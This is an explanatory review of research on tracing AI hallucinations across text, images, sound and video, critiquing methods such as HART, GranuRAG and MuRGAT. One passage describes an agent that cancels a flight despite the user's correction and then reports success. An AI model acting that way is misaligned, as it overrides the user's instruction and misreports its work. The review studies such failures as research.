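# Tracing AI hallucinations across images, sound and video, and through chains of evidence

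## How hallucinations are traced in text

Language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI search tools, sometimes write fluent statements that are false or that their source documents do not support. Researchers call these statements hallucinations. Tracing a hallucination means looking for the evidence that bears on it, the inputs that led to it and the step where the error entered. The evidence can be in any modality, meaning a kind of input or output: text, image, sound or video. It can also come in several pieces, where someone needs the first piece to find or understand the second. Each step from one piece to the next is called a hop. Most tracing methods, however, assume that the statement and the evidence are both text, and that a single passage is enough to check the statement.

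Newer models still hallucinate. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measured how often five models invent software packages, using almost 40,000 answers from each. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist. The best 2024 model in an earlier study had a rate of 3.59%, so the lowest error rate on this task has barely changed.

### What counts as a hallucination

Hallucination has no agreed definition. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) audited 91 papers from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error. It also surveyed 24 first authors. Of these, 23 thought researchers should distinguish confident errors from answers in which a model admits doubt, but only four said their own work had done so.

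Part of the disagreement is about what to check a statement against. For example, a model might receive a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, then answer a question about his home by saying that he is fictional and has no address. Someone who studies summaries would call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who studies general question answering would call it true. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) use this case in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* to argue that every evaluation should specify its reference (a document, an image, the facts of the world) and which source takes priority when two conflict. By their definition, a model hallucinates when at least one claim in its output is false according to that reference.

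*HAD* (2025) has a wider definition, which covers output that looks credible but is factually wrong or unfaithful to the context. We use this wider definition here, so a hallucination is content that is false or that the sources given to the model do not support. This affects what tracing can find, because a false claim usually has counter-evidence somewhere, while there may be nothing to retrieve for a claim that is merely unsupported.

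Long answers mix true and false statements, so tracing methods work on spans. A span is a continuous stretch of generated text examined as a unit, anything from a date to a whole sentence.

### Three questions called attribution

Papers on tracing use the word "attribution" for at least three tasks. A made-up news item from Liu and colleagues illustrates the differences. TechCorp reports quarterly revenue of $2.1 billion, short of the $2.3 billion analysts expected, and a model writes in its summary that the company exceeded expectations. Suppose also that the model first wrote notes on the article and then wrote the summary from them.

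Tracing a claim can mean finding the text that supports or refutes it, which here is the article's sentence about missing expectations. It can also mean finding what influenced the model, which might be that same sentence, misread, or an upbeat line elsewhere in the prompt. Or it can mean finding the step where the error entered, since the notes may already have been wrong or the mistake may have arisen only in the summary.

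Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, separated the first two jobs, which different research fields had developed under the same name. "Corroborative" attribution finds sources that back up an output, which may include sources the model never saw. "Contributive" attribution finds the sources that made the model produce the output. Plainer names for the two are support attribution and influence attribution, with support attribution broadened to include sources that refute a statement.

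Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) point out in *ContextCite* that when a model misreads its source, a search for support may find nothing, because the source doesn't contain the model's claim. A search for influence should still find the misread passage. Researchers can also check the result by ablation, removing part of the input to see whether the output changes.

*VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) calls the third job error localization, which means finding the stage of a multi-step process where unsupported content probably came in. This requires the intermediate outputs, because someone who has only the article and the summary can't tell whether an error came from the notes.

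The answers to these questions often differ in practice. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) gives the simple example of a model that has already learned that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a document that happens to say so. The citation is correct, but it doesn't show where the answer came from. Khan and Bhuyan (2026) measured something similar in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. They had a 7-billion-parameter model answer questions from five numbered passages, with one citation per sentence. Then they copied four words from the model's sentence into a passage it had not cited and ran the question again. In one run, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. After they added the four words to a plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer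 but cited the plot summary instead.

This happened for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims on three sets of questions drawn from Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set drawn from the web. Three models that other groups had trained further with rewards for correct answers did no better. The test shows how easily a few matching words attract a citation, so it gives only indirect evidence about what the model used the first time. But the original article was still among the five passages, so it is hard to argue that the new citation shows what influenced the claim.

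*Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) found a similar gap from the other direction, in that a method can be good at tracing what influenced a reply but poor at finding what is true. The task is to trace parts of an agent's reply back through a conversation. In one conversation, a user asks the agent to cancel a flight and a hotel, then corrects this to the hotel only. The agent cancels the flight anyway and reports success. The first request is the source of the error, and the correction is the counter-evidence. Across the paper's hallucinated examples, tracing with the model's attention weights recovered the source of the error with an F1 of 0.66, but the correcting evidence with an F1 of only 0.28 (F1 combines completeness and precision in a score from 0 to 1).

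### HART, stage by stage

*HART* (Hallucination Attribution Retrieval Tracing; Liang, March 2026) is designed to link each false span to a type of error, a cause and a relevant outside text. It is mainly a method for support attribution, with added labels that are meant to explain the error.

Liang first built a dataset from long factual answers by two models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct. A third model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with web search, marked the hallucinated spans. ChatGPT 5.1, also with web access, then picked counter-evidence for each span from Wikipedia and official websites. It was instructed to maximize the relevance of the chosen texts to the span, minus a penalty for texts that repeat one another. People checked the labels in batches, and a batch went back for relabelling if they disagreed with the model too often.

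In the first stage, HART receives the generated text and the start and end position of each hallucinated span. This is finer than common practice. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026), which presents an interface that matches single claims to evidence, reports that most systems link answers to sources by document, paragraph or sentence.

In the second stage a classifier assigns the span to one of four hallucination types, which describe what is wrong on the surface: entity, factual, logical or fabricated. This is a coarse scheme beside the 11 categories of *HAD*. A separate classifier then assigns one of five error mechanisms, which are supposed to describe how the error arose. Going by their names, these are taking one entity for another, stretching a claim too far, faulty inference, material leaking in from the context, and filling a gap with something plausible. Both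 classifiers are versions of BERT, an older and smaller language model, and both work from the span plus a window of text on either side of it. Most spans fall into a single class on each scale:

| Label | Share in Qwen answers | Share in Mistral answers |
|---|---|---|
| Type: factual | 72.6% | 83.1% |
| Type: entity | 16.8% | 10.0% |
| Type: fabricated | 10.3% | 6.1% |
| Type: logical | 0.3% | 0.9% |
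| Mechanism: fabrication heuristic | 84.3% | 84.4% |
| Mechanism: entity mismatch | 12.3% | 10.9% |
| Mechanism: overgeneralization | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Mechanism: reasoning failure | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Mechanism: context leakage | 0.5% | 0.8% |

The last stage is evidence retrieval. The search covers a single collection of 34,943 texts, which Liang made by pooling the evidence for all the spans.

1. An embedding model turns every text in the collection into a vector, a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions.
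2. HART builds several queries for each span, with different amounts of the surrounding text. A span that is only a year or a surname gives a search very little to go on.
3. The same embedding model turns each query into a vector, and an index returns the texts whose vectors lie nearest. All vectors have length one, so the dot product of two of them equals the cosine of the angle between them, and a higher value means a closer match.
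4. A second model, a cross-encoder, scores the candidates again. The embedding model processes each text alone, so its vector for a document is the same whatever the query. The cross-encoder takes the span and one candidate together as a single input and returns one score for the pair. This is slower but catches more detail, which is why HART uses it only on the shortlist.
5. HART returns the candidate with the highest score.

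The result for each span consists of the span, its type, its mechanism and the evidence, which Liang calls an evidence set. But the algorithm ends with an argmax over single documents, so it returns only the text that scored best, or several if they tie. No step checks whether two texts together would settle a claim that neither settles alone.

The main measure is Recall@k. In HART it is the share of spans for which at least one of the first k results counts as a match:

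Recall@k = (1/N) · Σ Z_k(h_i)

where N is the number of spans and Z_k(h_i) is 1 if the top k results for span h_i include a match, and 0 otherwise. HART's Recall@1 is 0.80 on the Qwen spans and 0.75 on the Mistral spans. BM25, a standard method that ranks documents by shared words, gets 0.11 and 0.10. Looking at five results instead of one raises HART's figures only to 0.83 and 0.79, so when the right text turns up at all it is mostly in first place.

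In a separate test with parts of the system switched off, embedding search alone has a Recall@1 of 0.41. Adding the cross-encoder raises it to 0.52, adding multiple queries instead raises it to 0.62, and adding both raises it to 0.71. The cross-encoder doesn't change Recall@10, which stays at 0.71 with one query and 0.86 with several, because it only reorders the shortlist that the search returns.

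### What the scores measure

These are good numbers, but the task is narrower than the one a user would face, partly because HART does not have to find the hallucinations. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) shows how hard that is on LongFact++, the dataset that HART builds on. Its best detectors, small classifiers trained on a model's internal states, caught 68% of the hallucinated content for the same Qwen model and 69% for Mistral-Small-24B, with false alarms allowed on 10% of the content that was not hallucinated. If detection and retrieval failed independently, a full pipeline on the Qwen answers would retrieve the right evidence for a little over half of the hallucinations (0.68 × 0.80 ≈ 0.54). This is a rough estimate because the two papers score different units.

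The collection also makes the search easier than it would be on the open web. It consists of the annotated evidence, so every span that has evidence has a matching text, which ChatGPT 5.1 chose for its relevance to the span. On the open web, the needed page may be missing, or may be among thousands of pages on the same subject that do not settle the question. The collection is fairly large, at nearly 35,000 texts, but almost all of them are about other errors.

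A retrieved text counts as a hit if its embedding is similar enough to that of the annotated evidence. This is reasonable, because two different pages can state the same fact and an exact comparison would mark one of them wrong. But Liang gives no value for the threshold, and embedding similarity is a doubtful test of whether two texts state the same fact. "TechCorp missed analyst expectations" and "TechCorp beat analyst expectations" differ by only one word, so a text that repeated the error might well pass as a hit.

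The retrieval method has the same problem. Liang assumes that texts on related facts lie close together in the embedding space and that texts with conflicting facts lie far apart. Counter-evidence conflicts with the span by definition, so if the second assumption held, a search for the nearest texts would tend to rank it low, and HART would fail. HART mostly succeeds, which suggests that the second assumption is wrong, at least for this embedding model, and that the search works because a false claim and its correction are about the same thing.

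HART aims to retrieve evidence that supports or refutes a span, but none of the four parts of its output records which of the two the evidence does, so the user has to read the text and decide. This does no harm on the benchmark, where every span is false and the stored evidence refutes it, but it would matter a good deal for a statement of unknown truth. There is some reason to doubt that users will do this checking. Martin-Boyle and colleagues had 26 researchers edit text written by a language model, once with claim-by-claim evidence and once with ordinary source citations. The researchers trusted the model less when they saw the detailed evidence, but relied on its text just as much.

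The reported figures are also not quite consistent. Mean reciprocal rank, another standard measure, gives a span 1 point if the first match is in first place, half a point if it is in second place, and so on. When only the top result counts, it should equal Recall@1 as Liang defines it. The two are equal for HART (0.80 on the Qwen spans), but BM25 has a mean reciprocal rank of 0.30 and a Recall@1 of 0.11. This may be because the paper computes recall for the baselines more strictly, for instance as the share of all annotated evidence found. By mean reciprocal rank, HART still scores much higher than BM25, but by a factor of about 2.7 rather than seven.

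The test with parts of the system switched off raises a similar doubt. Plain embedding search scores 0.41 at the first result in that test, while the Sentence-BERT baseline, described in almost the same terms, scores 0.09 and 0.08 in the main comparison. The full system's 0.71 in that test is also lower than its score on either dataset. The order of the methods is probably right, but the sizes of the gaps between them are unreliable.

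The mechanism classifier is right 83.3% of the time on validation data, but about 84% of all spans are labeled "fabrication heuristic", so a program that always gave that answer would do about as well. The type classifier is right 79.1% of the time and may also be little better than a constant guess, since the largest class makes up 73% of one dataset and 83% of the other. Liang reports no accuracy for the rarer classes, where a label would be useful to a user. The labels also affect the joint success rate, which is offered as a measure of the whole pipeline. At the first result, this rate is 0.63 on the Qwen spans and 0.54 on the Mistral spans, well below the figures for retrieval alone.

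The paper calls its method causal tracing, but each mechanism label is a second model's judgement, based on the finished text, of how the first model went wrong. The method assigns labels and retrieves texts, but never changes the model or its input to see whether the error goes away, so better accuracy would not make the labels causal. In *Distributional Semantics Tracing*, Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues (2025) do intervene, patching the model's internal representations to measure how its reading of a word drifts from one layer to the next.

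Kim and colleagues use an easier test that needs no access to the model's internals. They reword the question without adding hints. If any rewording produces the correct answer, the model could reach the fact but failed to apply it. If none does, the knowledge is probably missing or out of reach. The labels stabilize after about ten rewordings, though a longer search could still find a correct answer. HART does not distinguish these two cases, which need different repairs. Changing the prompt may fix the first, while the second probably needs outside knowledge or retraining.

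### What HART leaves for later

Liang names two directions for future work, cross-modal attribution and chains of evidence with several hops. Checking some ordinary statements requires both. One example is a caption on a photo of the Sydney Opera House that says an architect born in Oslo designed this building. The caption names neither the building nor the architect, so a search based on its words could return a page that is accurate about an architect from Oslo but unrelated to the photo.

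To check the caption, someone has to recognize the building, find out who designed it, and then find out where that person was born. HART cannot process the photo, so it cannot recognize the building. Even if it is given the building's name, it searches only once, for the text that best matches the caption. Finding the architect's birthplace requires another search, using the name found by an earlier one.

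## Finding and marking evidence in images, sound and video

HART compares a span with stored passages and returns a passage short enough to read and cite. The photo of the Sydney Opera House is harder to handle in two ways. The search has to compare a sentence with a picture, and once it finds the right picture, someone still has to decide which part of it is the evidence. The source unit, meaning the piece of input credited as evidence, could be the whole picture, one building in it or a few letters on a sign. In a recording, the source unit is a stretch of time, and in a video it can be a region with a start and end time.

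Many recent systems compare text with images directly instead of describing every image in words and searching the descriptions. They do this because someone has to write each description before knowing which detail will matter, and converting images to text tends to lose things like page layout.

### The modality gap

CLIP, a widely used model for comparing text with images, has a text encoder and an image encoder that produce vectors in a shared space. It trains on batches of captioned images, learning to pick the right caption for each image and the right image for each caption from the cosine similarities between their vectors. A photo of Mount Fuji should therefore lie close to the words "Mount Fuji".

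When a search compares images and text as vectors in a shared space, the right image usually lies closer to a text query than most other images do. But image vectors and text vectors tend to occupy separate regions of the space, which *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) defines as the modality gap. An unrelated text can therefore lie closer to the query than the right image does. In *Closing the Modality Gap for Mixed Modality Search*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give the example of a search for Mount Fuji that ranks a picture of the mountain below the sentence "this is a great paper".

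To measure the effect, Li and colleagues replaced a growing share of the documents in a text collection with screenshots of the same text. The content stayed the same, so a search with perfect alignment would do equally well throughout. They scored the results with NDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents rank near the top of the first ten results. CLIP scored 0.22 when everything was text and 0.36 when everything was a screenshot. With 99% screenshots it scored 0.02, because the few remaining text documents ranked first whether or not they were relevant. The team then simulated the bias by giving every screenshot a similarity of zero, and got almost the same curve.

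Researchers disagree about what causes the modality gap. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argued in *Mind the Gap* that each encoder maps its inputs into a narrow cone of the embedding space at the start of training, and that the training objective then keeps the two cones apart. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists several later explanations, including too little training and biased training data.

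The gap is close to a constant offset, so Li and colleagues remove it by subtracting from each vector the average for its modality:

e′(text) = e(text) − mean of all text vectors

e′(image) = e(image) − mean of all image vectors

This raised NDCG@10 by up to 26 percentage points on their benchmark of mixed collections, and they report the same pattern for searches over video and sound. It may also reduce performance on later tasks, as two other attempts to narrow the gap after training sometimes did, according to *Decipher the Modality Gap*.

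In *Chaos in the Text*, Sun, Peng and colleagues (2026) found the same dip in mixed collections with newer retrievers built on multimodal models, which take in text and images together. When they added irrelevant Wikipedia text to a collection of images, performance fell sharply, while the same number of irrelevant images did much less harm. For most queries about a set of slides, a misleading piece of text scored higher than the slide with the answer.

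In their tests, subtracting the averages recovered only part of the loss. One CLIP model's NDCG@10 fell from 0.48 on the original collections to 0.09 on a mixed one, and the correction raised it to 0.36. The score for SigLIP2, a related model, fell from 0.41 to 0.04 and rose to 0.17 with the correction. The mixed collection also pooled six datasets, so part of each drop probably comes from searching more items.

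Sun and colleagues show why separate training on each modality can't fix this. Adding a constant to every image's score leaves the ranking among images unchanged, so nothing in that training corrects an offset between images and text. Their own method, Trident, gives the model three versions of each relevant document (text, image and both together) and makes all three compete against the irrelevant documents at once. Apart from a constant, the training loss is

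−log ρ + KL(u ‖ r)

where ρ is the total probability that the model gives to the three correct versions, r is how it divides that probability among them, and u is an equal split. The first term rewards finding the document in any form, and the second penalizes favoring one form over the others. They report better results on mixed collections with both CLIP and the newer kind of retriever.

The gap matters most for tracing when the only evidence against a claim is a picture. A search like HART's over a mixed collection would then tend to return text on the same subject, and the user would have no sign that it had missed the picture.

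### When a claim needs an image

A simple way around the gap is to search text and images separately. *Is a Picture Worth a Thousand Words?* (2026) does this on MOCHEG, a set of claims from the fact-checking sites PolitiFact and Snopes, with a collection of about 3 million sentences and 138,000 images. One model retrieves sentences, and a version of CLIP trained further for the task retrieves the image nearest to the claim, so the search never ranks images against text. However, it returns an image for every claim, even when no image in the collection can settle it.

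The study then tested whether the images help. It gave four models the text evidence that professional fact-checkers had chosen, and measured how often they reached the right verdict with and without an image:

| Model | Text only | Plus the fact-checkers' image | Plus a retrieved image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 50.9% | 50.6% | 49.0% |
| Llama-3.2-V | 49.6% | 46.2% | 41.2% |
| GPT-4o | 64.2% | 63.5% | 63.0% |
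| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 62.7% | 62.0% | 59.6% |

All four models did worse with an image, but when the image was the fact-checkers' own, every model except Llama lost less than one point. The losses were larger with retrieved images, so poor retrieval probably causes much of the harm.

Two annotators reviewed 112 claims where adding the image changed whether GPT-4o was right. The image had corrected 51 verdicts and made 61 wrong. The annotators judged the image necessary for 32 claims and unnecessary for the other 80, where it repeated the text or was irrelevant to the claim. One of the 32 claims is that a mayor in *The Simpsons* cancels a trip to the Bahamas while already there. The text evidence is about a real mayor of Austin who flew to Mexico, and only a still from the episode shows the scene.

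GPT-4o would reach 68.0% if a system could always choose the input that leads to the right verdict. This figure probably overstates the value of choosing well, because three attempts at a verdict are more likely to include the right one than a single attempt is, even if the image makes no difference.

The study's system, AMuFC, uses two models. The first writes an assessment of whether the image is necessary, and the second reads that assessment along with the evidence and gives a verdict. With retrieved evidence, accuracy was 54.6%, against 47.7% without the first model. Deleting the images that the first model classified as unnecessary gave only 49.2%, so removing them explains little of the gain. The first model was trained on assessments written by GPT-4o, and its comments may help the second model in other ways, such as by explaining how the text relates to the claim.

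### How much of the picture to cite

Once a system has a relevant image, it has to mark the evidence in it. *Atomic Visual Entailment* (Vethiappan, Soydaner and Wijnholds, 2026) includes a picture of someone in mid-air on a bicycle, with the statement that a skater is being photographed. A box around the person's head and shoulders would leave out the bicycle, which is what makes the statement false. A box around the whole picture would include the bicycle, but the same box could be used for any other statement about the picture.

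The usual score for a box, intersection over union (IoU), penalizes both mistakes. It divides the area the predicted box shares with the correct box by the total area the two cover. A box that surrounds the correct region but is four times as large scores 0.25, and so does a box that covers only a quarter of it. A common cut-off for a match is 0.5. IoU assumes a single correct region, which is doubtful here because the bicycle alone and the bicycle with its rider are both reasonable answers.

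### Proving that something is absent

If a caption mentions a dog and there is no dog in the picture, no single region proves the caption wrong, so someone has to search the whole image. The evidence against the caption is that the search found no dog, and its strength depends on how good the search was.

A hypothetical detector finds the dog in 90% of pictures that have one and wrongly reports a dog in 5% of pictures that don't. If it reports no dog, that empty result multiplies the odds that there is no dog by 0.95/0.10, or 9.5. If it found only half of all dogs, with the same rate of false reports, an empty result would multiply the odds by only 1.9. Small or half-hidden objects are harder to find, so an empty result is weaker evidence that an object is absent from a crowded picture.

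A photo also shows only part of a scene. *From Scenes to Elements* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,422 photos of 71 landmarks in Macau and labeled which of each landmark's main architectural elements were visible. The average photo showed 34% of these elements. Close-ups averaged 22% and panoramas 58%. A photo of a church that shows no bell tower is therefore weak evidence that the church has none. Similarly, a family photo with no dog in it refutes "the photo shows a dog" but not "the family has a dog".

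Recordings raise the same difficulty. To show that nobody mentioned the budget at a meeting, someone has to listen to the whole recording, and even then they can't rule out a mention in a part of the meeting that wasn't recorded.

### Boxes from a grounding model

A grounding model takes an image and a phrase and draws boxes around whatever matches the phrase. *Atomic Visual Entailment* uses one as the last step of a system that decides whether an image supports a statement, contradicts it or leaves it undecided:

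1. A language model splits the statement into atomic facts, the smallest claims that can be checked separately.
2. Two multimodal models each judge the statement in six ways, sometimes as a whole and sometimes through its atomic facts. This produces 12 verdicts, each with a written reason.
3. A small classifier picks the final label. It receives the verdicts and their scores, but not the image, the statement's wording or the reasons.
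4. Another model takes the reason behind a verdict that agrees with the final label and extracts a short phrase from it. The grounding model, Grounding DINO, then looks for that phrase in the image.

The last step runs only for supported and contradicted statements, because there is nothing to box when the image leaves a statement undecided. For a contradicted statement, the phrase names what the image shows instead, such as "person on bicycle" in the skater example.

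This handles absence well when something else has taken the missing thing's place. The rider's bicycle rules out a skateboard, at least at that moment. But a box around a cat shows only that there is a cat, and the picture could also contain a dog. If the caption mentions a dog and the picture shows an empty lawn, there may be no useful phrase to extract.

The results show some sign of this. Vethiappan and colleagues took 2,500 supported and 2,500 contradicted statements and compared the boxes with existing human annotations of the same photos. The extracted phrase matched an annotated object for 86.9% of the supported statements but only 77.3% of the contradicted ones. They attribute the lower rate to absent objects and mismatched attributes. When the phrase matched, the top box was in the right place for 82.3% of the supported statements and 85.2% of the contradicted ones. Multiplying the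 two rates for each group gives a confirmed box for about 72% of the supported statements and 66% of the contradicted ones.

These scores measure whether the grounding model found the phrase in the image, and are weak evidence of whether the phrase settles the statement. The annotations mark objects named in photo captions, so an accurate box around an object that doesn't settle the statement could still count as a success. The system labels 80.3% of statements correctly overall, but it recognizes only 68.2% of undecided statements. The rest get another label and become eligible for a box, which a reader could easily mistake for proof.

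The box also doesn't show what influenced the final label. It illustrates the reason for one of the 12 verdicts, but the classifier that chose the label never received the image or any of the reasons.

Splitting statements into atomic facts can also reduce accuracy. When the models judged each fact separately and a fixed rule combined the results, they corrected 468 statements that they had misjudged as a whole, but misjudged 644 that they had previously judged correctly. Presenting the facts together avoided this loss, so context matters in the statement as well as in the image.

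### Lists of scene elements

Chen and colleagues' system, GranuRAG, starts with a photo and a list of elements of the landmark that might appear in it, such as a pediment or a Christian emblem, with a description of each.

A detector proposes regions that look like columns, carvings or other architectural parts. When two boxes overlap by more than 80%, the system keeps the smaller one to preserve detail. This threshold has a large effect on the final texts, which a panel of three language models scored at 83.9 out of 100 with the threshold at 80%, but 68.0 at 70% and 65.2 at 100%. A multimodal model then compares each remaining region with the descriptions and picks the best match. If none fits, the system drops the region. The output is a set of elements, each tied to a region and a description. A final model writes about the photo using only these elements and some general facts about the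 landmark.

The option to answer "no match" helps when a listed element is absent from the image. In one example, the list for a church included twin bell towers that were not visible in the photo. A model given the full list and told to reason step by step described the towers anyway, including bronze bells, while GranuRAG left them out. But GranuRAG also leaves out visible elements that the detector misses, so a user can't tell whether an omitted element is missing from the photo or was just not detected.

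Chen and colleagues measured how well the final texts stay tied to the elements. Precision is the share of elements cited in the text that the system had detected, and recall is the share of detected elements that the text cites. They also counted the sentences that no element supports. These are the results for three of the writing models, first with the full list and then with GranuRAG:

| Model and input | Precision | Recall | Unsupported sentences |
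|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, full list | 0.70 | 0.36 | 85% |
| GPT-4o, GranuRAG | 0.99 | 0.66 | 62% |
| Qwen-VL-Max, full list | 0.77 | 0.36 | 78% |
| Qwen-VL-Max, GranuRAG | 0.97 | 0.62 | 53% |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet, full list | 0.76 | 0.22 | 94% |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet, GranuRAG | 0.96 | 0.43 | 69% |

The precision figures overstate the system's accuracy because they compare the text with the elements the system detected. If it wrongly detects a tower and then writes about the tower, this counts as correct. GranuRAG's writing model receives little except the detected elements, so it is unlikely to cite many others. Against human labels, GPT-4o's detected elements had a precision of only 0.70 and a recall of 0.66. Qwen-VL-Max did better, with 0.85 and 0.82.

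Even in the best case, 53% of sentences have no supporting element. Some of these may be harmless remarks about the building's atmosphere, or facts that no photo could confirm, such as the 24.6-meter width of the church's facade. The measure doesn't separate these from invented details, so it is hard to know how worrying the figure is.

The main limit is that the system depends on a list someone has to write in advance. That is practical for 71 landmarks but not for arbitrary photos, and the system can't cite anything missing from the list, such as a dog on the church steps.

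### Quotes mapped to page regions

Scanned pages and slides are a special case because they contain sentences, so a model can quote evidence instead of giving box coordinates. In *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels* (Liu, Zhang and Xiao, 2026), the model receives a question and images of every page of a document, and returns an answer with word-for-word quotes as evidence.

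Separate software then finds the quotes. A layout parser divides each page into blocks, such as a paragraph, a table or a figure, and an embedding model turns each quote and a picture of each block into vectors. The system matches quotes to blocks so as to maximize

Σ cos(quote j, block assigned to quote j)

with no block used twice. The output is a page number and a box for each quote. This step compares text with images, as CLIP does, but all the candidates are images, so there is no irrelevant text to push the right block down the ranking.

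Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on 719 questions about 440 documents in English and Chinese, with a median length of 34 pages. Recall is the share of necessary evidence that a cited box matches, with an IoU of at least 0.5. The last two columns give the share of correct answers that came without adequate evidence:

| Model | Recall, coordinates | Recall, quotes | Poorly supported, coordinates | Poorly supported, quotes |
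|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.3% | 39.9% | 97.0% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 1.3% | 34.9% | 92.1% | 47.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.0% | 25.9% | 87.3% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 8.1% | 46.9% | 82.1% | 40.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.3% | 29.9% | 95.9% | 48.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 7.8% | 44.5% | 87.1% | 38.6% |

The improvement is large for all six models, and answer quality changed by less than 2.5 points for five of them. The exception, Qwen3-VL-8B, lost 6.2 points, mostly on questions that involve calculation. Coordinates can work for other models, though. The benchmark paper reports a recall of 68.9% for Gemini-3.1-Pro with coordinates, on a slightly larger set of questions. The open models probably had too little training in this output format.

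The parser contributes some of the improvement. When Liu and colleagues moved each predicted box to the block it overlapped most, recall with coordinates rose to between 5.0% and 23.5%. They also searched for blocks without the quotes. Using the question alone as the query gave 22.7% to 29.1%, and adding the model's own answer gave 32.5% to 42.8%, which beat the quotes for three of the six models. Like HART, that last search looks for evidence after the answer exists. A match found this way can support an answer without having influenced it, and the same may be true of the quotes.

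Quotes work much less well for figures than for tables or text. Recall for figures was 9.9% with Qwen3-VL-8B, 12.7% with Qwen3.5-27B and 19.7% with Gemma-4-31B, while all three models reached at least 34% for tables and 38% for text. For Qwen3.5-27B, quotes were barely better than coordinates, which found 11.3% of the figures. The test had only 71 figures, so these numbers are rough, but the reason for the gap is clear enough. The method finds a figure through its caption or notes, and a figure with no caption has no text to quote. When asked about the colors and shapes of the markers in a chart, Qwen3-VL-8B described the chart instead of quoting text, and the system matched the description to a heading on the previous page.

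Extra training helped overall but made citations less precise. Liu and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-VL-8B for correct answers with relevant and complete evidence, using another model as the judge, and its recall rose from 39.9% to 51.3%. However, the number of regions it cited per answer also rose, from 2.1 to 4.6, and citation precision fell from 37.6% to 26.5%. When they cut its citations back to the original number, recall was about 31%, lower than before training.

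The matching step also assigns a block to every quote, so even an invented quote gets a box on a real page. Many quotes were inexact. Depending on the model, only 15% to 40% appeared word for word within a single block, although some of the others were real text that ran across two blocks. Low similarity between a quote and its block is a useful warning sign. For Qwen3.5-27B, keeping only the 20% of citations with the highest similarity raised precision from 30.6% to 43.6%, but more than half of these citations still missed the necessary evidence.

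## Checking the citations that models give to video and sound

Much of what happens in a video has no words to quote, unlike a scanned page, so developers can ask the model to cite timestamps instead. A reader then only has to play a few seconds of the recording to check each claim. But a precise timestamp may look convincing even when the recording doesn't support the claim.

Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called MuRGAT to measure how well such citations support a model's claims. They presented it in *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* at ICML 2026, a large machine-learning conference. The models answer multiple-choice questions about videos and explain their reasoning. They must end every factual sentence with its evidence, given as a modality and a time, such as "(audio, 0:42–0:46)".

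### How MuRGAT scores an answer

1. A language model picks out the observable sentences, which describe something a person could see or hear in the input. It drops sentences that contain only reasoning, general knowledge or opinion.
2. Another model splits each observable sentence that has a citation into atomic facts, after replacing pronouns so that each fact makes sense alone. Each fact normally inherits all of its sentence's citations.
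3. A multimodal model receives the cited segments and judges whether together they entail the fact, meaning that they fully prove it. It also judges each citation separately.

The scores are

Coverage = observable sentences with a citation / all observable sentences

Recall = facts that their citations fully support / all facts in cited sentences

Precision = relevant fact–citation pairs / all fact–citation pairs

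Attribution = 2 · Precision · Recall / (Precision + Recall)

MuRGAT score = Coverage × Attribution

Suppose a model writes this about a cooking video: "The chef adds salt to a copper pan and says the sauce needs ten minutes (visual, 0:10–0:14; audio, 0:15–0:18). She leaves the lid off. So the sauce will be ready before the pasta." The first sentence contains three claims: the chef adds salt, the pan is copper, and she says the sauce needs ten minutes. The video confirms the first and third, but the pan is steel.

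Recall is 2/3. Each of the three facts inherits both citations, making six pairs. Only two pairs are relevant (the picture for the salt and the sound for the ten minutes), so precision is 2/6. Attribution is therefore 0.44. The sentence about the lid is observable but has no citation, so coverage is 1/2 and the final score is 0.22.

If the pan had been copper, every fact would have good evidence, but precision would still be 3/6 and attribution 0.67. Two shorter sentences, each with its own citation, would get perfect scores for the same content. This penalty probably has little effect on the published results, because only 71 of the 600 sentences that people checked had several citations grouped at the end.

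### The conclusion goes unchecked

The last sentence of the example, about the pasta, doesn't count. Wan and colleagues drop such sentences because no segment of video could prove a statement like "therefore option B is wrong", and a model shouldn't lose points for leaving it uncited. As a result, the score doesn't measure whether a conclusion follows from the facts.

For example, a lecturer might say that repulsive forces are positive on her graph, which shows a curve that is below zero at some point. A model could cite both facts correctly and then conclude that the force at that point is repulsive. Its MuRGAT score would be perfect, although the conclusion is backwards. Answer accuracy would reveal the mistake only if it led to the wrong option, and a model can reach the right option by luck or through a second mistake.

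To check this step, a judge would have to decide whether the conclusion follows from the two facts, perhaps together with some background knowledge. Each link in a chain of citations needs the same kind of check.

The filter also gives models an odd incentive to put inferences in separate sentences, where they aren't penalized. A sentence that mixes observation with inference stays in, and its inference will probably be treated as a "fact" that no segment can prove.

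### What people found when they checked

Wan and colleagues had people score four models on 20 questions, which gave 80 responses. Half the questions came from WorldSense, which is mostly about recognizing what happens in a video, and half from Video-MMMU, which uses educational videos with graphs and figures and requires more reasoning. All the figures are percentages:

| Model | WorldSense attribution | WorldSense accuracy | Video-MMMU attribution | Video-MMMU accuracy |
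|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni-Instruct | 35.4 | 56.0 | 14.9 | 67.4 |
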